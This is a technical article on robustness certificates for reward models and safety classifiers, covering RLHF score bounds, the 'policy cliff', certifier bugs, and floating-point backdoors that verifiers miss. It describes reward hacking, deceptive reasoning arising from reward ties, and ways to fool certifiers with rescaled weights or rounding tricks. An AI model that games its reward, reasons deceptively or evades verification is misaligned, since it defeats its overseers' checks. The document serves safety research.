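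Because the error in the weights is unknown, the method sets τ at a chosen percentile of the radii in each batch. One experiment used the 40th percentile, so 40% of the responses pushed the language model in the opposite direction to the one the reward model's output indicated. A theorem supports the radius for the last layer, but using it with a percentile threshold is a heuristic.

To test it, Ono and colleagues used a stronger model in place of human judges. They trained a smaller reward model on pairs of responses labelled by the stronger model, then trained a language model against the smaller one. The stronger model then compared the language model's outputs with reference responses written by people, and the table shows the percentage of comparisons that the outputs won. The first four rows are for summarising Reddit posts and the last two are for AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general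 instructions.

| Language model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Best of three other methods | Sign-robust training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
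| Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaFarm | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

Sign-robust training did best in five of the six settings, although some of its leads are within the variation between runs. On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training left the language model worse than before, an example of reward hacking, in which the learned reward rises while real quality falls. Ono and colleagues tuned every method using the stronger model's judgements, which a developer without such a model couldn't do. Sign-robust training also failed to prevent collapse when the penalty for drifting from the original model was very weak.

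Ono and colleagues also tested sensitivity to the input by adding random noise to its embedding vectors. Responses with larger Δⱼ kept the sign of their advantage more often, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Δⱼ may therefore indicate input sensitivity with little computation, but it gives no guarantee for a particular change in the text.

We can adapt the derivation to errors in the feature vectors. If each of the K vectors moves by at most ρ, then hⱼ − h̄ moves by at most 2ρ(K − 1)/K, so the sign is safe if

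**ρ < K · |Aⱼ| / (2(K − 1) · ‖w‖).**

With K = 8, an advantage of 0.5 and ‖w‖ = 1, ρ can be up to 0.29. As with the hidden-state certificates for classifiers, this bound doesn't show which rewordings are covered.

A limited search found no published certificate for a language reward model against changes in its input text. The subset sampling described earlier could provide one if rewards are clipped to a fixed range. If each sample keeps 10 of 100 tokens and each response may contain one wrong token, certifying a ranking would require the two averaged rewards to differ by more than 20% of the range. Nobody seems to have tested whether a reward model can judge a response from a tenth of its tokens.

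### What a score error does to the chosen response

Suppose we did have a uniform bound, so that the received score s̃ of every response is within η of its true-input score s. A common use of a reward model is to generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score. Let a be the best response according to s and b the one that s̃ selects. Then

**s(b) ≥ s̃(b) − η ≥ s̃(a) − η ≥ s(a) − 2η.**

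The system loses at most 2η in learned score. A shared offset doesn't count towards η, because it cannot change which response ranks first. If all the scores for a prompt rise by between 4.9 and 5.1, we can subtract 5 and use η = 0.1.

The bound does not limit how much the two responses can differ. If a careful refusal scores 5.00 and a harmful answer scores 4.95, an error of 0.03 in each score can cause the harmful answer to be selected instead, although its learned score is only 0.05 lower.

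### What a score error does to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, the language model is called the policy, written π(y) for the probability of response y to a given prompt. Training usually maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref. The exact solution is

**π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(s(y)/β) / Z,**

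where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes a constant minus β times the divergence between the policy and the solution. That is largest when the two are equal.

If every score moves by at most η, the factor e^(s(y)/β) changes by at most a factor of e^(η/β) in either direction, and so does Z. The probability of any response therefore changes by at most a factor of

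**e^(2η/β).**

| Penalty strength β | Largest factor for η = 0.1 | Largest η that keeps the factor below 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.035 |
| 0.05 | 55 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 490 million | 0.0035 |

The probability of a harmful response could rise from 0.1% to about 5% with β = 0.05, but only to about 0.12% with β = 1. Viswanathan and colleagues trained with β values of 0.05 and 0.01, and Ono and colleagues with values from 0.01 down to 0.001. Only the ratio η/β matters, so multiplying both the scores and β by 10 gives the same policy, and it is impossible to judge η without knowing β.

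The factor is a worst case, reached only when the scores of different responses move in opposite directions. It also applies only to the exact optimum, which real training approaches but does not reach. Even so, a score bound that looks tight can allow large changes in behaviour at the penalties researchers use.

### The policy cliff

Without a penalty, the change can be abrupt. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studies how the best policy depends on the reward when a model chooses one token after another. The value Q of a token is the total reward that the model can still collect after choosing it, with each later step counting γ times as much as the one before. If the reward at every step changes by at most η, the total changes by at most η(1 + γ + γ² + …), so

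**Q changes by at most η / (1 − γ).**

The values are therefore Lipschitz in the reward, but the best policy may not be continuous. Xu proves that the policy changes continuously if, for the given reward and all nearby ones, every situation has a single best token. When two tokens tie, the policy can jump. To prove this, Xu raises the value of one tied token by a tiny amount e and works backwards to a reward that produces the new values. This reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)e but makes the raised token the only best choice.

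Randomising between tied tokens doesn't remove the jump. If the policy picks uniformly among m tied tokens, the same tiny change makes it always pick one of them, which moves (m − 1)/m of the probability to that token.

Exact ties are rare in scores with many decimal places, but near-ties have a similar effect. If the best token leads by g in value, the choice will not change as long as 2η/(1 − γ) is below g. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001, the lead has to exceed 0.2. The ranking certificate has the same kind of condition, but here errors accumulate over many steps.

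A jump between equally good responses does no harm, but a jump can be dangerous when the tied responses differ in ways the learned reward does not measure. Xu gives the example of a reward for correct final answers only, under which honest reasoning ties with a shortcut with an invented justification. Xu uses such ties to explain several reported cases of deceptive reasoning and ignored instructions. The explanation is plausible, though much of the evidence comes from reinterpreting other researchers' experiments.

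Xu also shows that entropy regularisation, which rewards the policy for staying random, makes the policy Lipschitz in the reward. The KL penalty has the same effect when the reference model gives all responses equal probability. For a small β, however, the policy no longer jumps but is still very sensitive to changes in the reward, as with the factor of 55.

### Stable scores and the true reward

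All the bounds so far compare learned scores with other learned scores. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 paper that Lukas summarises in a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the learned reward with the true one. It examines when a low average error on the training data guarantees low regret. Regret measures how much true reward the resulting policy loses, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

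A chatbot example shows how the guarantee can fail. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, and harmful answers written in some odd style make up one in a million training examples. A reward model that wrongly gives those answers slightly more than 1, and is correct everywhere else, has an average error of about 0.000001. The policy that maximises this reward always gives harmful answers in that style, so its regret is 1.

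If the training data cover every possible situation and action, a small enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But the permitted error is proportional to the probability of the rarest situation-action pair. If that probability is one in a billion and we allow a regret of 0.1, the guarantee requires an average error below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reward's range. This condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

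Choosing different training data may not help. Suppose the permitted average error is 0.01 and there are 100 bad policies, no two of which ever produce the same response. Their shares of the training data add up to at most 100%, so at least one policy has a share of 1% or less. A reward model can be badly wrong about that policy's responses and stay within the permitted error, so no training distribution is safe in this case.

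A KL penalty makes rare responses harder to reach but doesn't exclude them. Under the optimal policy, an extra reward of d multiplies a response's odds by e^(d/β). With β = 0.05, a mistaken extra reward of 1.04 is enough to offset a reference probability of one in a billion. The paper proves a general version of this result for reward models trained with Bradley–Terry and policies trained with a KL penalty.

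These are worst-case results about reward models that could fit the data, and they don't show how often training produces such a model. Lukas acknowledges this and calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

A certificate against input errors would not rule out a bad reward model, because it does not involve the true reward. For example, a reward model might add 0.001 for every token in a response. Its score is stable, since editing one token changes it by at most 0.001, but a policy trained on it without a penalty will pad every response to the length limit.

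Stability can help near the training data. Suppose the learned reward has Lipschitz constant L, the true reward has constant M, and some training example within distance r of the input has an error of at most δ. Going from the input to that example and back gives

**error at the input ≤ δ + (L + M)r.**

The bound is useful only if r is small. For the robot arm, with L = M = 2 and the nearest training trajectory at a distance of 0.5, the bound exceeds 2, while true rewards might run from 0 to 1. For text, M may be large too, because inserting one "not" can turn good advice into dangerous advice. Training a policy also tends to move its responses away from the data, which increases r.

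If the learned reward were within δ of the true reward for every candidate response, choosing the highest-scoring response would lose at most 2(η + δ) in true reward. An input certificate reduces only η.

Researchers have certified true reward in control tasks, where an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. *ReCePS* (2024) computes a lower bound on an agent's average total reward when an attacker can alter its observations by a limited amount. The method smooths the agent's decisions with random noise and estimates the bound from many simulated episodes. The simulator supplies the reward in such tasks, for example as a game score, so the bound applies directly to the true reward. Language tasks need a reward model because most responses have no such score.

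## Checking whether a certificate holds for the deployed system

Suppose the supplier of a score function guarantees to an operator that "for any input error up to 0.1, the score moves by at most 0.05". The proof may be correct and still not apply to the system the operator runs. Answering six questions clarifies most of what the guarantee leaves unspecified, and takes far less work than checking the proof.

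1. What does the 0.1 measure, and for which inputs? If it is a Euclidean distance over 200 readings, all of them can be wrong at once by only 0.007. If it is the largest change in any one reading, all of them can be wrong by 0.1. The operator also has to clip or reject inputs outside the certified domain.
2. Do real errors stay within 0.1? Where a better instrument can supply the true values, the operator can measure the errors. If none of 300 randomly sampled errors exceeds 0.1, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of such errors do. This is no evidence about an attacker or a sensor that fails in a new way.
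3. Does the guarantee hold around every input? "Any input error" is not the same as "any input", and the proof may cover only a list of test inputs.
4. How certain is it? A smoothing certificate has a small error probability, and an average over typical inputs is not a worst-case guarantee at all.
5. Which function does the proof cover? It may be the smoothed score while the filter uses the raw one, or an earlier version of the weights. A checksum of the certified file settles the second point.
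6. What happens before and after that function?

Preprocessing often has the largest effect on the size of the perturbation a certificate covers. A certificate might apply to the values that enter the network, after the software has divided each reading by its standard deviation of 0.25. This division quadruples every distance, so an error of 0.1 in the readings reaches the network as 0.4. A text filter might cut each message at 512 tokens. If an attacker inserts one token at the start of a full-length message, the last token drops out, and the classifier receives a text two edits away from the original, one insertion and one deletion.

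Later steps can also enlarge the score error. If a training program divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses, and that standard deviation is 0.1, a score error of 0.05 becomes 0.5.

### Lipschitz constants that are too small

A certified radius is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, so an underestimate of the constant makes every radius too large. Power iteration errs in this direction. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate of a vector and leaves the second alone has a spectral norm of 2. Starting from the vector (1, 1), power iteration gives 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997. With a margin of 1, the correct radius is 0.5, but a program that stopped at the first estimate would report 0.63. Starting from (0, 1), it would get 1 at every iteration and report a radius of 1. A random start makes this failure very unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

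Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above, so stopping early gives a weaker certificate but still a valid one. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time. After n rounds, it computes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm of the resulting matrix, and takes the 2ⁿ-th root of that value. For the same matrix as above, the successive estimates are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

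Ordinary programming errors can do more damage than the choice of algorithm, as Tobler and colleagues found in the published code for GloRo. They trained a non-robust classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last, which leaves the network's function unchanged. But the GloRo code adds 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. When the weights are tiny, the vector is much shorter than 10⁻⁹, so the division leaves it too short and the code underestimates the norm.

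The certifier then certified the model as correct and robust on 98.42% of the 10,000 test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so no more than about 13% of the test set can be robust at that radius. Someone who publishes a model online could deliberately rescale its weights this way.

The code had two other faults. It certified any input whose class scores were all equal, at any radius, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. For a network with tiny weights, rounding could also reduce the computed Lipschitz constant to zero.

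Their remedy is a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language that checks a mathematical proof of the code. It uses Gram iteration and calculates with exact fractions. The proof costs computing time but very few certificates:

| Network | Time to compute the bounds | Certified | Certified by the GloRo code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, radius 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.76% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 46.42% |

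The program computes the bounds once, and each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. The CIFAR-10 network classified just 57.7% of images correctly.

### Rounding inside the network

Even a flawless certifier of this kind proves robustness only for a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after almost every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the verified certifier and found that the slack in the Lipschitz bound is not always large enough to cover the rounding error.

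For networks with ordinary training, the false certificates were harmless because they appeared only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary digital images found no false certificates at the radii people use.

The result changes if an attacker chooses the weights. Murray added a bias of 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference. But near 1,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to 0.03 and subtracting it again gives 0. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of them at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same change produced 204 false certificates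 on clothing images and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates. These are minimum counts, because the search can miss counterexamples.

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray therefore keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and adds two terms. For a single score, the same argument gives

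**η = Lε + E(x) + E(x′),**

where E(x) bounds the rounding error at the received input and E(x′) bounds it at every input within ε. To compute E, the method goes through the network layer by layer. Each layer stretches the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm and adds new rounding error of its own. A separate check rules out numbers too large for the format.

Rounding error grows with the number of products a unit sums. For n products, the relative error is up to about n/2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic and n/2¹¹ in 16-bit arithmetic. For n = 4,096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, these limits are about 0.0002 and 2. A relative error of 2 makes the bound useless. Many chips multiply in 16 bits but add in 32, and that case would need its own analysis.

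Murray's check takes milliseconds per input and reduces certified accuracy only slightly on all the tested models except the CIFAR-10 one. For that model, comparing the 32-bit network with a 64-bit copy before deployment recovers most of the lost accuracy. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program that applies it does not. The theory also excludes activations such as the sigmoid, whose computation involves rounding, so a safety classifier would need to apply its threshold to the raw score.

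### The same weights on different hardware

The order of operations matters as well as the precision. Computers split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts depends on the chip, the software library and the batch size. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish verifiers that are sound for the exact network from those that are sound for the program people run. They know of no verifier in the second group that handles an unpredictable order of operations.

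To demonstrate the gap, they hid a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. One unit adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴. The sum is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴ and the sum is 0. The rest of the backdoor changes the prediction when the sum is 0. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

The output of other versions depended on the order in which the terms of a longer sum were added. In PyTorch on one graphics card, the same network scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

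Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. A configuration passed if it certified none of them. All ten failed on the precision backdoor, including those of β-CROWN. All ten detected the easiest order backdoor, six failed on a harder one, and all failed on the hardest. The hardest one did not activate in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, but they argue that a sound verifier should still have allowed for it.

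The experiment used sabotaged networks, so it doesn't show that other networks fail this way. It matters most to operators who get both the weights and the certificate from someone else. They can keep the hardware, library, precision and batch size constant, and ask for a proof that follows the order of operations used in that setup. Szász and colleagues also mention the option of fixed-point arithmetic, where every rounding error has a known limit.

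Murray's rounding bound is a third option, since it holds regardless of the order in which the program adds the products. A unit with weights of 2²⁴ would make the rounding terms so large that the certificate should fail the check. The bound covers only the fully connected networks and the number format for which Murray derived it.

Compressing a model to save memory causes a simpler version of the problem. Rounding the weights to 8 bits produces a different network, so the supplier has to compute its Lipschitz constant again. Brau and colleagues also point out that LipNeXt uses reduced precision during training to keep its matrices orthogonal with less computation, so its constant is only as reliable as the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

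### Whether certificates add security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may do little for security even when the mathematics is right. Their central point is that a tampered input can have its own certificate. The conditional guarantee still holds in that case, as explained at the start. They also raise several practical objections.

If an attacker can change the input by at most ε and the certified radius is larger, no search will succeed, whatever the attacker knows. Certificates can help attackers only on inputs with smaller radii, by showing them where not to search. Cullen and colleagues recommend restricting certificates to people with trusted access, but anyone who has the weights of a Lipschitz network can work out the radii anyway.

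Attackers also don't have to limit their changes by the distance measure the certificate uses. Cullen and colleagues give a formula for converting a radius from one distance measure to another, for example from Euclidean distance to the largest change in any one coordinate. No such formula exists for a rotated picture or a paraphrased request, so for those changes the operator needs a different certificate or has to rely on tests.

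Cullen and colleagues add that a certified radius is hard to interpret without context. A radius of 2 might include all the other samples in a data set or none of them, and many published radii are too small to cover every change that people can't see. A sensor's measured error provides that context, but text has no equivalent.

They also criticise the evidence. Papers rarely compare how much computation different kinds of certificate need, and keep using the same few image datasets. Their example of a fair comparison is the yearly verification competition, although it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods. An operator can fill part of this gap by running the candidate methods on recent inputs from the deployed system, which is fairly easy because computing a radius requires no labels.

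The faults in GloRo support their concerns about software quality. They want a shared, openly reviewed code base, similar to the OpenDP project for differential privacy (a method of protecting personal data with random noise). The Dafny certifier partly addresses these concerns, but it can handle only small networks.

The broadest worry is "security theatre", in which the word "guarantee" persuades people to drop other protections. Critics who raise this accept that partial protection is better than none, but expect the false confidence to outweigh the benefit. This prediction about how operators behave rests mostly on an analogy with differential privacy and would be worth testing. In the meantime, suppliers can reduce the risk by stating the distance, the input error and the exact weights next to the guarantee.

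### Certificates in "guaranteed safe AI"

Other researchers want to rely on proofs much more heavily. Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of high-risk systems should have to show that they are safe, using three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain
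- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

They doubt that testing alone can give enough confidence. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

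A certificate for a learned score would be one step in such a proof. For the robot arm, the world model would include the assumption that each trajectory's readings are within ε of the true values. The specification might be that the gripper never presses on a person with more than 20 newtons. The verifier would have to prove this for everything the controller might do over time. A bound on the reward model shows how far sensor errors can move its score, but not what the arm does next.

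In many tasks nobody can write the specification as a force limit, so a developer might instead require a learned harm score to stay below 0.5 for every outcome the system can bring about. The specification is then probably the weakest part of the proof. A system that optimises something else within that limit will tend to find outcomes that the harm score wrongly rates as safe, and a robustness certificate only guarantees that nearby outcomes get a similar wrong rating. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and begin their account of why AI safety is hard with the gap between what people specify and what they intend.

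The best defense of a proof is that people no longer have to ask whether the system might misbehave in some untested situation. They only have to check whether the specification and the world model are right, and they can read both. This works well for a specification like a 20-newton force limit, but badly for a harm score with billions of parameters, which nobody can check by reading.

Skalse and colleagues also suggest combining components. If two detectors each miss 1% of dangerous inputs and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.01%. Independence is a poor assumption against an attacker who looks for inputs that fool both.

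### Auditing the opening claim

Suppose the opening guarantee comes with the robot-arm reward model. The supplier explains that 0.1 is a Euclidean distance over the 200 rescaled readings, that the software clips them to the range from 0 to 1, and that the proof is a global Lipschitz bound with L = 0.5. The operator then checks the rest. In this invented example, each finding changes the bound:

| Finding | Proven score error |
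| --- | --- |
| Supplier's figures: L = 0.5, ε = 0.1 | 0.050 |
| By the data sheets, the sensor error can reach 0.103 | 0.052 |
| L came from power iteration, and Gram iteration gives 0.53 | 0.055 |
| The deployed copy has 8-bit weights, for which L is 0.56 | 0.058 |
| Rounding during execution adds up to 0.0001 at each of the two inputs | 0.058 |

The stated limit of 0.05 is therefore unproven, but the operator still has a usable bound, because a global Lipschitz constant gives a score error for any ε. Other answers would have left no guarantee at all:

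- The proof covers only a list of test trajectories.
- The supplier certified a smoothed score, but the robot's training uses the raw one.
- The 0.05 is an average over simulated sensor noise.
- The data-sheet tolerances hold for only 95% of readings.
- Someone can alter the readings by more than the sensors' own error.

Even the small correction from 0.05 to 0.058 can invalidate a certificate. If each score can change by at most 0.05, the ranking of two trajectories is certified when their scores differ by more than 0.10. If the limit is 0.058, the difference has to exceed 0.116, so a pair whose scores are 0.11 apart is no longer certified.
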